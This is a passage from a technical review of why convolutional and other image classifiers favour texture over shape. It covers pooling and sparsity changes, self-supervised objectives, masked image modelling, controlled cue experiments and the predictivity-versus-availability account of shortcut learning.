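If local receptive fields and pooling cause texture bias, changing them should reduce it. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tested this by dilating max-pooling in ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. A 3 by 3 max-pooling layer normally takes the largest of nine adjacent responses. With a dilation of 2, it takes the largest of nine responses spaced two positions apart, which span a 5 by 5 area.

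Sawada and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and dilated its max-pooling without changing any of the convolutional weights. They then trained only the final classifier on each of six small datasets. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet with dilated convolutions. The table gives accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Standard network | Dilated max-pooling | Dilated convolutions |
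|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues describe the effect of dilated max-pooling as a clear shift towards shape, but their figures don't support this well. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the first four datasets and fell slightly on the other two, so the average didn't change. The gain on silhouettes amounts to about seven images out of 1,400. The larger changes are losses on textures and dog breeds, which suggest that the network became worse at using texture without becoming better at using shape, perhaps because its later layers had never been trained on the output of dilated pooling.

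The results with dilated convolutions are more convincing. Dilation improved accuracy on all four datasets with less texture, by between 1.1 and 4.3 points, but lowered it on dog breeds by 26.5 points. Training with wider convolutions therefore seems to help a network use shape, but greatly reduces accuracy where fine detail matters. Neither network was tested on cue-conflict images, so it's unclear how much these changes would affect whether a network classifies by shape or texture.

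### Keeping only the strongest responses

Another structural change limits how many responses pass to the next layer, without changing the receptive fields. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) took the idea from the visual cortex, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one image. For each pattern detector, their "Top-K" operation keeps the strongest responses across the image and sets the rest to zero. On a map of 28 by 28 positions, keeping 20% leaves 157 of 784 responses.

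The idea is that strong responses tend to mark distinctive parts of an object, while texture produces many weaker responses spread over its surface. To check this, Li and colleagues generated images that matched a VGG16's responses with and without the strongest ones. Leaving out the strongest responses removed much of the structure and left mostly texture.

Adding Top-K to AlexNet and VGG16 after training raised their shape bias on the cue-conflict images to about the level of the best transformers in the comparison, or higher. The training data and learned weights stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a network's architecture affects whether it favors shape or texture. But shape bias is a ratio, so part of the rise could come from fewer texture answers rather than more shape answers.

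Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s with Top-K on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, chosen for their distinctive shapes, and ran each experiment three times. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on versions with unrelated textures.

| Network | Ordinary, set 1 | Restyled, set 1 | Ordinary, set 2 | Restyled, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
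| With Top-K | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| With Top-K, strengths averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Top-K improved accuracy on the two sets of restyled photographs by 6.1 and 7.3 points, with no loss on ordinary photographs. In the last row, the network replaced all the responses it kept for each detector with their average, so only their positions varied. It still did better than the ordinary ResNet-18 on the first restyled set and about as well on the second, which suggests that much of the information about shape lies in where the strongest responses occur.

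These gains are modest, and ten classes with distinctive shapes are much easier to classify than all of ImageNet. Kayyam treats sparsity as proof that a purely structural change can shift a network away from texture, but not as a solution. In Kayyam's tests, sparsity helped on simple synthetic shapes but not on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing. Kayyam's explanation is that suppressing local responses doesn't by itself give a network a representation of global shape.

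## Whether training without labels removes the bias

Most of the networks in the architecture experiments learned from ImageNet's labels. If those labels cause texture bias, a network that learns from the same photographs without them should rely on texture much less. Hermann and colleagues tested this with four self-supervised objectives, which are training tasks that don't use ImageNet's labels. They used AlexNet and ResNet-50 so that they could compare each result with a supervised network of the same basic design.

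A network trained without labels can't name what is in a picture, so researchers have to add a classifier before they can run the cue-conflict test. They normally train that classifier on ImageNet's labels, which means that nearly all experiments of this kind reintroduce, in the last step, the labels they are meant to remove.

### Four objectives that need no labels

In rotation prediction, a program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. The method's inventors argued that this requires recognising the objects and their usual pose. Many textures should help little. Gravel, for example, looks much the same at every angle, whereas the position of a dog's legs usually shows how the photograph was turned.

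Exemplar matching trains a network on several altered copies of each photograph. Hermann and colleagues used batches of 512 photographs with eight randomly cropped copies of each, and turned about two thirds of the copies grey. The network converts each copy into a list of numbers, called its features. Training makes the features of copies of the same photograph more similar than those of copies of different photographs. Since different crops of a cat often share only its fur, this objective should favour texture.

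SimCLR also matches altered copies, but it adds strong colour distortion and blur to the random crops. Its loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log( exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) )

Here, s is the similarity between the features of two copies of one photograph. The sum runs over the similarities between the first copy and every other copy in the batch, including its partner. The constant τ sets how much small differences in similarity count, so when τ is 0.1, raising a similarity by 0.2 makes its term about 7.4 times as large. The loss is small only if a copy is much more similar to its partner than to any other copy in the batch. Cropping should push SimCLR towards texture, as in exemplar matching, and blur and colour distortion away from it.

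BigBiGAN trains three networks together. A generator turns random codes into images, and an encoder turns photographs into codes. A discriminator receives an image and a code and classifies the pair as coming from the generator or the encoder. The generator and encoder are trained to make their pairs harder to distinguish, so the encoder has to represent photographs with the same kind of codes that the generator uses to make images. Since a convincing image needs both shape and texture, there is no obvious reason for this objective to favour either.

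ImageNet's labels may encourage texture bias because they require a network to make fine distinctions, such as telling one dog breed from another. Rotation prediction doesn't require this, but exemplar matching and SimCLR require even finer distinctions. The network has to separate two photographs of the same breed, in effect treating every photograph as its own class. If fine distinctions are what make texture useful, these two objectives could produce as much texture bias as the labels do.

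### Results for AlexNet and ResNet-50

After training, Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers, added new final layers and trained those on ImageNet's labels.

| Network and training | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, supervised | 17.5% | 41.2% | 29.8% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, rotation | 21.6% | 24.3% | 47.0% | 44.8% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 12.6% | 29.5% | 29.9% | 37.2% |
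| ResNet-50, supervised | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, supervised with SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% |

None of the self-supervised networks reached a shape bias of 50%, and exemplar matching made the ResNet-50 more texture-biased than supervised training did. The exemplar-trained ResNet-50 had a shape match of 7.5%, barely above chance. A network can therefore become strongly texture-biased even when its convolutional layers are trained without labels.

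Rotation prediction had the largest effect on AlexNet, and Hermann and colleagues found it significantly less texture-biased than supervised training in both architectures. But the ResNet-50's shape bias rose almost entirely because its texture match fell, while the share of images it assigned to neither the shape's class nor the texture's class grew from 38.3% to 56.0%. AlexNet's shape match rose by 4.1 points, but its shape bias would have reached only 34.4% instead of 47.0% if its texture match had stayed the same. Both rotation networks were also much less accurate on ordinary photographs, so part of the apparent move away from texture is probably weaker recognition.

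BigBiGAN is better evidence that the objective matters, since shape match rose by 4.2 points. If its texture match had equalled the supervised network's, its shape bias would have been 26.9%, about 5 points above the supervised figure. But its training differs from supervised training in the generator, the discriminator and the rest of the procedure, so it's hard to say which of these helped.

### Giving a supervised network SimCLR's augmentations

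SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the self-supervised ResNet-50s, 15.1 points above the standard supervised one. This gap doesn't show that labels cause texture bias, because SimCLR's training uses colour distortion and blur, which also raise shape bias in supervised networks. Hermann and colleagues therefore included a supervised ResNet-50 with the same augmentations and training settings as SimCLR. Its shape bias was 40.4%, compared with SimCLR's 37.0%.

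This comparison is the most informative in the table because it comes closest to changing only the objective. Labels didn't make the network more texture-biased. The supervised version matched the shape on 23.1% of images and SimCLR on 17.3%, so labels may have helped it recognise shape. But the comparison is too weak to show that labels reduce texture bias. Each figure comes from one network, and the supervised version was also better at recognising textures and ordinary photographs. The gap in shape bias is only 3.4 points, about the same as the spread among the ordinary supervised ResNet-50s in the same paper.

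The augmentations made a much larger difference, and their effect didn't depend on removing the labels. The supervised network trained with them scored 18.5 points higher than the one trained without them, with no loss of accuracy. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since SimCLR trained for 1,000 passes through the data and longer training also raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' combined recipe.

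### Other methods that match views

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 supervised networks with eight self-supervised ResNet-50s, all trained with contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo-v2. Five of the eight had the strong texture bias seen in supervised networks. The other three, SimCLR networks of different widths, followed texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions. Their shape bias was therefore about 39% to 42%, close to the 39% of Inception-V3, a supervised network. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether SimCLR's objective or its augmentations explained the difference, but the supervised control suggests it was the augmentations.

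They also checked whether networks made mistakes on the same images. Two networks that are each right on 20% of images will agree on 68% of them by chance, either because both are right (4%) or because both are wrong (64%). Error consistency counts only the agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings, self-supervised networks agreed with supervised ones as much as the networks in each group agreed with one another. Both groups agreed far less with people. Labels therefore seem to have had little effect on which images the networks misclassified. But the networks also had other things in common, such as the ImageNet photographs and the labels used for the final classifier, which could explain some of the agreement.

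Ryali and colleagues' results look more favourable to training without labels. Their MoCo-v2 and BYOL networks scored 5 to 7 points higher than a supervised ResNet-50, though SwAV with its small crops scored lower. But the supervised network was trained with only random crops and flips, whereas training for MoCo-v2 and BYOL also alters colours and blurs images. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, colour distortion alone raised a supervised ResNet-50's score by 6.3 points, about the size of this gap.

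Ryali and colleagues also changed the augmentations while keeping each objective the same. They replaced the background behind the main object with plain grey or with the background of another photograph. For MoCo-v2 they added images with the same background but a different object, which the network had to treat as different from the original. This raised MoCo-v2's shape bias to 33.4%. Backgrounds from other photographs raised BYOL's to 31.0%. These gains of 3 to 5 points, made without labels, are not much smaller than the difference between the self-supervised and supervised networks.

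Lu and colleagues also applied their developmental schedule of blur, contrast and colour to SimCLR and BYOL, two methods that train without labels. The schedule raised shape bias on mini-ecoset, ecoset and ImageNet, as it had in supervised networks.

However, experiments can only partly separate the objective from the augmentations in methods that match views. A supervised network can train on unaltered photographs because the labels provide the training signal, but SimCLR needs altered images because two identical copies would be trivial to match. Ryali and colleagues call augmentations "the primary teaching signal" of such methods. The SimCLR control shows what happens when a supervised network trains on the same altered images, but SimCLR can't be trained without them to test the effect of its objective alone.

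### Scoring features without the labelled classifier

The final classifier is a problem mainly for the networks that remained texture-biased, because it could have caused the bias. Even if a self-supervised network's features described shape and texture equally well, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs would give most weight to whichever features best predict the labels. If those were texture features, the complete network would be texture-biased.

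Hermann and colleagues ran two checks on the classifier. First, they retrained the final layers of a supervised AlexNet in the same way as for the self-supervised networks, using milder crops. Its shape bias barely changed, from 30.6% to 29.9%. Second, they replaced AlexNet's three final layers with a single linear one, which raised shape bias by 2 to 4 points for every objective. The rotation network reached 51.1%, but it matched the shape on only 20.6% of images and the texture on 19.7%, so it assigned about 60% of them to neither class. The details of the classifier therefore matter a little, but both checks still used ImageNet's labels.

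A nearest-neighbour analysis does not need a classifier trained on labels. For each cue-conflict image, such as a knife with elephant skin, Hermann and colleagues found the five others with the most similar features. They marked each neighbour as matching the image's shape, its texture, both or neither, and used these marks to classify the image. They excluded neighbours made from the same shape or texture photograph, so a texture match for the knife had to come from a different photograph of elephant skin.

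| Training | AlexNet, shape | AlexNet, texture | ResNet-50, shape | ResNet-50, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10.2% | 12.6% | 4.3% | 60.5% |
| Rotation | 13.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Exemplar | 3.6% | 30.6% | 0.3% | 40.8% |
| BigBiGAN | – | – | 15.9% | 34.9% |

Texture dominated in all four ResNet-50s, including the three whose features were learned without labels, so the labelled classifier can't be the source of texture bias in those three. If anything, the classifier made two of them look less texture-biased. Shape accounts for 7% of the rotation network's shape and texture matches without the classifier and 32% with it. For BigBiGAN, the figures are almost the same, at 31% and 32%.

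The difference may arise partly because a classifier can ignore features that don't help it, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance depends on all of them. Texture covers the whole surface of a cue-conflict image and may affect more of the features than shape does. The nearest-neighbour analysis therefore measures how strongly texture affects the features overall, which isn't quite the same as measuring what a network would use to name an object.

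The supervised AlexNet, by contrast, was nearly balanced between shape and texture, and the rotation version leaned slightly towards shape. But for both versions, about three quarters of the images fell into the "neither" group, so these networks didn't group the images clearly by either cue. Hermann and colleagues also took AlexNet's features from its last pooling layer, which still records where in the image each pattern occurs, but took ResNet-50's from after global pooling, which discards position. Two knives in different parts of their images could therefore have quite different features in AlexNet. It's unclear how much of the contrast comes from the architectures and how much from the choice of layer.

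The analysis also leaves out SimCLR, which had the highest shape bias among the self-supervised ResNet-50s. It therefore isn't known whether texture already dominated SimCLR's features or whether the classifier trained on labels made the network texture-biased.

### Filling in hidden patches

Masked-image modelling offers another way to test how the training objective affects the bias, because its task doesn't depend on crops or colour changes. It divides a photograph into patches, hides some of them and trains a network to predict what was there. The best-known version, the masked autoencoder (MAE), uses a vision transformer and normally hides 75% of the patches. In an image of 14 by 14 patches, it receives 49 and has to reconstruct the other 147. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels in the hidden patches. To fill in the missing part of a dog's back, the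 network has to predict roughly how the outline continues and also reproduce the fur.

Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, argue that MAE has more in common with view matching than it seems to. They rewrite its loss as a comparison between two views of the same photograph, one containing only the visible patches and the other only the hidden ones. In their account, the network learns features that stay similar when part of an object is covered. These features might favour shape, if the network handles a missing part by learning how the parts fit together, but it could also do so by recognising the same fur in whatever remains visible.

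In Kong and Zhang's measurements, a supervised transformer had the lowest shape bias. MAE's was higher, but not as high as that of MoCo v3, a contrastive method. Kong and Zhang suggest that MAE learns more about texture because it is trained to reconstruct pixels. To test how much the reconstruction mattered, they built C-MAE, which hides patches in the same way but compares the features of two views of an image with a contrastive loss. Its shape bias was similar to MoCo v3's. This fits their explanation, but C-MAE also needed random colour changes, because training quickly failed without them. Since colour distortion raises shape bias by itself, C-MAE's higher score may not be due to the change of loss.

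Longer training moved all the masked models towards texture. Kong and Zhang think that these networks quickly learn to complete an object's shape and then learn its texture during the rest of training. This is plausible for a loss that measures pixel errors, because once the outline is in the right place, most of the remaining error may be in surface detail. However, they plotted these results without giving numerical values and didn't directly test the proposed order of learning. The shift still matters when comparing models, because MAE and similar methods often train for many hundreds of passes over the data, and a shape bias measured early in training may not last.

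In *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022) reached the more positive conclusion that masked-image modelling tends to increase shape bias. Their method, MaskDistill, gives a "student" transformer a photograph with about 40% of its patches hidden. The student predicts features rather than pixels, and its targets are the features that an already trained "teacher" network computes at the hidden positions from the complete photograph. Peng and colleagues tried several teachers and measured shape bias with two of them, MAE and CLIP (a network trained to match images with their captions). In both cases, the student had a higher shape bias than its teacher.

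This result doesn't contradict the drift that Kong and Zhang found, because a student that predicts features needn't reproduce details such as individual hairs. But it is weak evidence that hiding patches caused the increase, because learning from a teacher's features might have had the same effect on its own. Peng and colleagues also trained students with nothing hidden, which after 300 passes were about as accurate as those trained with hidden patches (85.3% against 85.0%), but they didn't compare the shape bias of the two groups.

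Labels also had more influence on these networks than in the earlier experiments, because Peng and colleagues measured shape bias after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which adjusts all of a network's weights to the labels rather than only those of a final classifier. Kong and Zhang found that fine-tuning weakens what masked training teaches. Before fine-tuning, MAE's features for a partly hidden image closely resembled those for the complete image. Fine-tuning reduced the resemblance, though it remained stronger than in a network trained only with labels. The MaskDistill scores therefore reflect both masked training and training with labels.

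### Newer self-supervised networks

Some recent self-supervised networks rely more on shape than texture, but they usually differ from older ones in more than their training objective. Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and found a significant preference for shape on both the cue-conflict images and their revised test. DINOv2 networks are transformers trained on 142 million images, over a hundred times as many as ImageNet has. These results therefore can't establish whether the preference comes from the absence of labels, the architecture or the amount of data.

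Kim and colleagues also made a closer comparison between three self-supervised ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, including a DINO network and later versions of SimCLR and MoCo, and a supervised one trained with random crops as its only augmentation. On the cue-conflict images, they found no significant difference in preference (p = 0.684), but with only three self-supervised networks, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. On the revised test, the self-supervised networks leaned significantly more towards shape (p = 0.009). That difference could come from the augmentations rather than the lack of labels, because supervised ResNet-50s trained on images with distorted textures showed a similar shift on the same test (p = 0.010).

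*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 25 transformers trained with labels, with captions, by filling in hidden patches or by the DINO method. Many of them contained enough information about shape for simple classifiers to do well on both natural and texturised images. This shows that the networks can represent shape, but not that they would rely on it more than on texture. The older ResNet-50s, for example, had a good deal of information about shape in their internal responses that their answers didn't reflect.

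*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on the effect of the training objective. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on the same 100 ImageNet classes with different objectives. The ordinary contrastive networks were all still texture-biased. One new method replaced one view of each photograph with a version that removed the effects of lighting and shading. This raised shape bias, but not to 50%.

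Only one method passed 50%, and it used shape as a training target. A separate program first extracted the silhouette of the main object in each photograph. During training, the network grouped silhouettes with similar outlines, and an extra term in the loss pulled each photograph's features towards the average of its silhouette's group. This result shows that a convolutional network can learn to rely more on shape than texture without labels if its objective rewards this. It doesn't show that removing labels favours shape, because ordinary self-supervised methods have no separate program to pick out the object.

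Training on silhouettes improved accuracy at first but limited it later. After 100 passes, the silhouette network classified 70.2% of images correctly, compared with 61.7% to 65.8% for six established self-supervised methods. After 400 passes, it reached only 71.8%, while the others reached 74.0% to 77.2%. The groups of silhouettes also matched the real classes less and less during training, which suggests that outlines alone weren't enough to tell the classes apart. Li and colleagues got their best accuracy, 78.0%, by training on silhouettes for 100 passes and then with ordinary MoCo-v2 for another 300.

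## Which cue a network learns when both predict the label

Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned from photographs, and nobody knows exactly how well shape and texture each predict the labels of those photographs. A network might rely on texture because it is the better cue in the data, or because the network tends to learn texture whatever the data. Artificial images can help separate these explanations, since the researcher decides how often each cue agrees with the label. If a convolutional network that starts from random weights learns to rely more on texture even when shape is just as reliable, that supports Kayyam's view that the architecture is responsible. If it doesn't, the photographs are the likelier cause, as Hermann and colleagues argue. Both sides have run such experiments, with opposite results.

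### Training on one cue at a time

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on three sets of images, each with its own version of shape and texture. They trained some networks to classify the images by shape and others by texture.

| Images | Shape | Texture | Classes per cue | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | The object's form | The surface added by style transfer | 16 | 716 |
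| Navon figures | A large letter | The small letters that form it | 26 | 2,875 |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | The object's class | The type of corruption, such as fog or motion blur | 19 | 80,750 |

The psychologist David Navon used these figures, large letters made of small ones, in the 1970s and found that people process the large letter faster than the small ones. In this version, every large letter appears with every other letter as its texture, so one cue barely predicts the other. The test images also contained new values of the irrelevant cue, so a network that had learned large letters, for example, had to recognise them when they were made of small letters it had never seen as texture. Each network made 90 passes through its training images. Hermann and colleagues repeated the training with between 5% and 100% of the images to see how many examples each task needed.

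Both networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The Navon figures give the clearest evidence, because both cues use the same alphabet and a perfect score is equally possible on either task. AlexNet learned the large letters from fewer images and in fewer passes than the small ones. Only BagNet-17, which has small receptive fields, learned texture more easily than shape.

The other two sets, the cue-conflict images and the corrupted photographs, are harder to interpret. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to name the textures in the cue-conflict images, people got only 14.2% right, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so some of the textures may be hard to recognise. The style transfer used to make these images also relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so the images aren't independent of the kind of network under test. The corrupted photographs include changes such as fog,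 which few people would call a texture.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the networks' inductive biases. The experiment supports only part of this, because only one cue predicted the label. The networks could learn shape when texture didn't predict the label, but they might still have favored texture if both cues had.

### Training on both cues at once

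Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* using Trifeature images, each of which shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each image is 224 pixels wide, and the shape fits inside a square 128 pixels wide, at a random position and angle. A patch 10 pixels across is enough to identify any of the textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 4,900 of these images with seven classes. Each shape always came with the same texture, so either cue was enough to predict the label, while colour varied independently.

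They then froze the trained network and trained a simple classifier to predict the shape or the texture from one layer's responses, to measure how much information about each cue the layer contained. Shape was considerably easier to decode than texture in both architectures. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, texture was harder to decode than before training, although texture predicted the label perfectly. When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was easier to decode than shape.

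This order matched how easily each cue could be decoded before training. Layers with random weights still carry a lot of information about an image. In an untrained AlexNet, a simple classifier could identify both the large and the small letters of Navon figures more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. On the Trifeature images, colour was the easiest cue to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that this order reflects the networks' inductive biases, which would favour shape over texture on these images.

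They also varied how often the two cues went together. When one cue always matched the label and the other matched it only some of the time, the less reliable cue was usually no easier to decode than before training, and often harder. This hardly depended on how often that cue matched the label, until the rate reached about 90%. A network therefore doesn't represent cues in proportion to how useful they are.

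However, a cue that is easy to decode doesn't necessarily determine the network's answers. Hermann and colleagues found that in the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with centre crops, shape was easier to decode than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). Yet AlexNets trained this way give more texture than shape answers on the same cue-conflict images. The Trifeature result would be stronger evidence for a preference if it included the networks' answers to images whose shape and texture indicated different classes.

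### Textured squares and circles

Kayyam found that networks favored texture over shape when either cue was enough to label every training image correctly. The images were 28 by 28 pixels and showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. The size and position of the shapes varied at random, so neither predicted the class. Kayyam trained an ordinary convolutional network, a convolutional network with sparse responses, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each network trained on 5,000 images for 10 passes, without augmentation, and Kayyam averaged its results over 10 runs.

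The networks then classified four kinds of test image. All of them were almost perfect on ordinary striped squares and dotted circles. On dotted squares and striped circles, where the two cues conflicted, accuracy in naming the shape fell sharply because the answers followed the texture. The other two kinds showed only texture or only shape, and the networks did better with texture. The sparse network had a substantial advantage on conflicting images and on shape alone, and was no less accurate on ordinary images, but this advantage didn't carry over to other image sets.

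*Position* presents these results as evidence for the architectural explanation, but the choice of networks makes this less certain. Kayyam blames local receptive fields and pooling, and a fully connected network has neither. Kayyam writes in the slides that in such a network "texture reliance must emerge from data alone", and also describes accuracy as consistently higher for texture alone than for shape alone. If that holds for the fully connected network too, convolution isn't necessary for a preference for texture on these images.

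The texture-only test also somewhat favors texture. Kayyam filled the whole image with stripes or dots to avoid revealing an outline, so these images contained more texture than any training image. The conflicting images don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence that the networks preferred texture.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

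| | Navon figures | Trifeature images | Squares and circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image width | 224 pixels | 224 pixels | 28 pixels |
| Number of classes | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| Cues that predict the label | One | Both | Both |
| Passes through the data | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Measurement | Accuracy on the trained cue | Ease of decoding each cue | Answers when the cues conflict |
| Result | Shape at least as easy | Shape favoured | Texture favoured |

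Image size affects how many pixels carry each cue. A square 10 pixels wide differs from a circle of the same width only at its corners, which contain about 21 pixels, while stripes and dots differ across the whole object. When the objects are 128 pixels wide, the corners contain about 3,500 pixels, so even a network that samples the image coarsely can detect them.

Coarse sampling, as in AlexNet's first layer, also makes fine texture harder to use. This may be one reason untrained networks carried less information about texture than about shape in the Trifeature images. In a 28-pixel image, a network can't sample that coarsely without losing the object too.

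The number of classes could matter too. A network can solve Kayyam's task completely by telling stripes from dots. Once it does this reliably, it makes almost no errors on the training images, so further training changes it little. With only two easily distinguished textures, this could happen before the network has learned much about corners. Seven or more textures at random angles take longer to learn, which gives the network more time to learn to use shape.

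None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which factors caused the disagreement. Together, the results make it unlikely that convolutional networks favour texture on every kind of image. The architecture may still matter, because which cues are easy to learn may depend on the network.

### Predictivity and availability

A network sometimes relies more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first half of each list contained a cue that a single layer could extract. The second half contained a harder cue, which depended on how inputs combined and required several layers. When the harder cue matched the label 90% of the time and the easy cue only 80%, a five-layer network still relied more on the easy one, which made it less accurate than it could have been.

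Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two influences at work here. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. Their "shortcut" cue is more available but usually less predictive, and their "core" cue is the reverse. To control both properties, they generate data from a simple mathematical model. Each example belongs to class y, which is either +1 or −1, and has two hidden numbers, one per cue:

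z = y × μ + noise

The noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1. A cue indicates the right class when z has the same sign as y, which is more likely when μ is larger. Predictivity is 90% when μ is 1.28 and 85% when μ is 1.04. In the main experiments, the noise in the two cues has a correlation of 0.6, so the cues tend to be wrong on the same examples.

The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

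x = αₛ zₛ wₛ + α꜀ z꜀ w꜀

where s stands for the shortcut and c for the core cue. Each w is a random direction in the 100-dimensional space, and α determines how strongly the cue appears along it. Only the ratio of the two α values matters. A high ratio can represent a shortcut that repeats in many places or one that varies over a wider range. The model can also make a cue less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which the trained network must then learn to undo.

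Suppose the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%. The best possible classifier gives the core cue about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. Its accuracy would fall by less than one point if it ignored the shortcut and by nearly six if it ignored the core cue. These figures don't depend on the α values, because an ideal classifier can cancel any difference in strength by adjusting its weights.

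To find out what a trained network does, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues give it 900 combinations of the two cues, spaced evenly over a grid. Let aₛ be the share of its answers that match the answer the shortcut alone would give, and a꜀ the same for the core cue. Their measure of reliance then amounts to

reliance = |2aₛ − 1| − |2a꜀ − 1|

A value of 1 means that the network uses only the shortcut, −1 means that it uses only the core cue, and 0 means equal use. Some use of the shortcut is sensible, so they subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier:

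shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

With these predictivities and a shortcut 64 times as available as the core cue, a trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. That is a large departure from the optimum, but a network with this bias could still use both cues about equally, because the same formula gives the optimal classifier a reliance of about −0.67. When the two cues are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is zero, so any positive bias means the network relies more on the shortcut. Networks had a positive bias in this case too, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues report that high enough availability can make a network rely more on even the less predictive cue.

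### Depth, nonlinearity and area

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the data the same. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias, as did networks with nonlinear units such as ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias.

The effect of depth does not carry over in a simple way to image classifiers' reliance on texture, although these networks are also deep and nonlinear. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-152 had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, despite being three times as deep. Its wider receptive field may make shape more available and so outweigh any general effect of depth. The networks in the depth experiment, by contrast, were fully connected and received the whole input from the first layer.

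To test availability in images, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut cue and the square's colour was the core cue. The shapes appeared at random positions without overlapping. The square covered 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the circle covered one to five times as many.

When both colours were 90% predictive, shortcut bias increased with the size of the circle. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when that colour was less predictive. The area a cue covers, which the paper calls its pixel footprint, can therefore affect how much a network relies on it, even when the two cues are otherwise similar.

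This experiment is more realistic than the one with lists of numbers, which used a very high availability ratio of 64. Repeating the same value in n places increases a cue's overall strength only by a factor of √n, so a cue would have to cover 4,096 times as many pixels to be 64 times as strong through repetition alone. If texture filled an image of 224 by 224 pixels, shape would have to occupy about 12 pixels. The ResNet's response to a fourfold difference in area is more relevant to texture bias.

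Photographs gave similar results. The Waterbirds dataset consists of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues made the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background matched it. As the match became more frequent, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, or when the researchers altered the background by removing parts of it, taking away its colour, blurring it or adding noise. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with only a new final layer, also responded to such changes. Blur and noise have a similar effect on shape bias, but here the researchers applied them only to the misleading cue.

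### The kernel argument

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use a result about very wide networks to explain why nonlinear networks are biased. After training, such a network's predictions depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the architecture. When the network learns the label of one input, its predictions for inputs that are similar by this measure also change. A cue that contributes more to similarity should therefore have more influence on what the network learns.

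They calculate how sensitive the predictions are to making each cue slightly stronger or weaker. For a linear network, the sensitivity is the same for both cues, whatever their availability. For a network with ReLUs, it is greater for whichever cue has the larger product of availability and μ. The shortcut therefore has more influence when

αₛ × μₛ > α꜀ × μ꜀

In the earlier example, the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core cue 90%. If they are equally available, their products are 1.04 and 1.28, so the core cue has more influence. If the shortcut is twice as available, its product rises to 2.07 and it has more influence, despite being less predictive. The two cues have equal influence when the shortcut is only 1.24 times as available as the core cue. Even a cue that is right 60% of the time would have more influence than the core cue if it were a little over five times as available.

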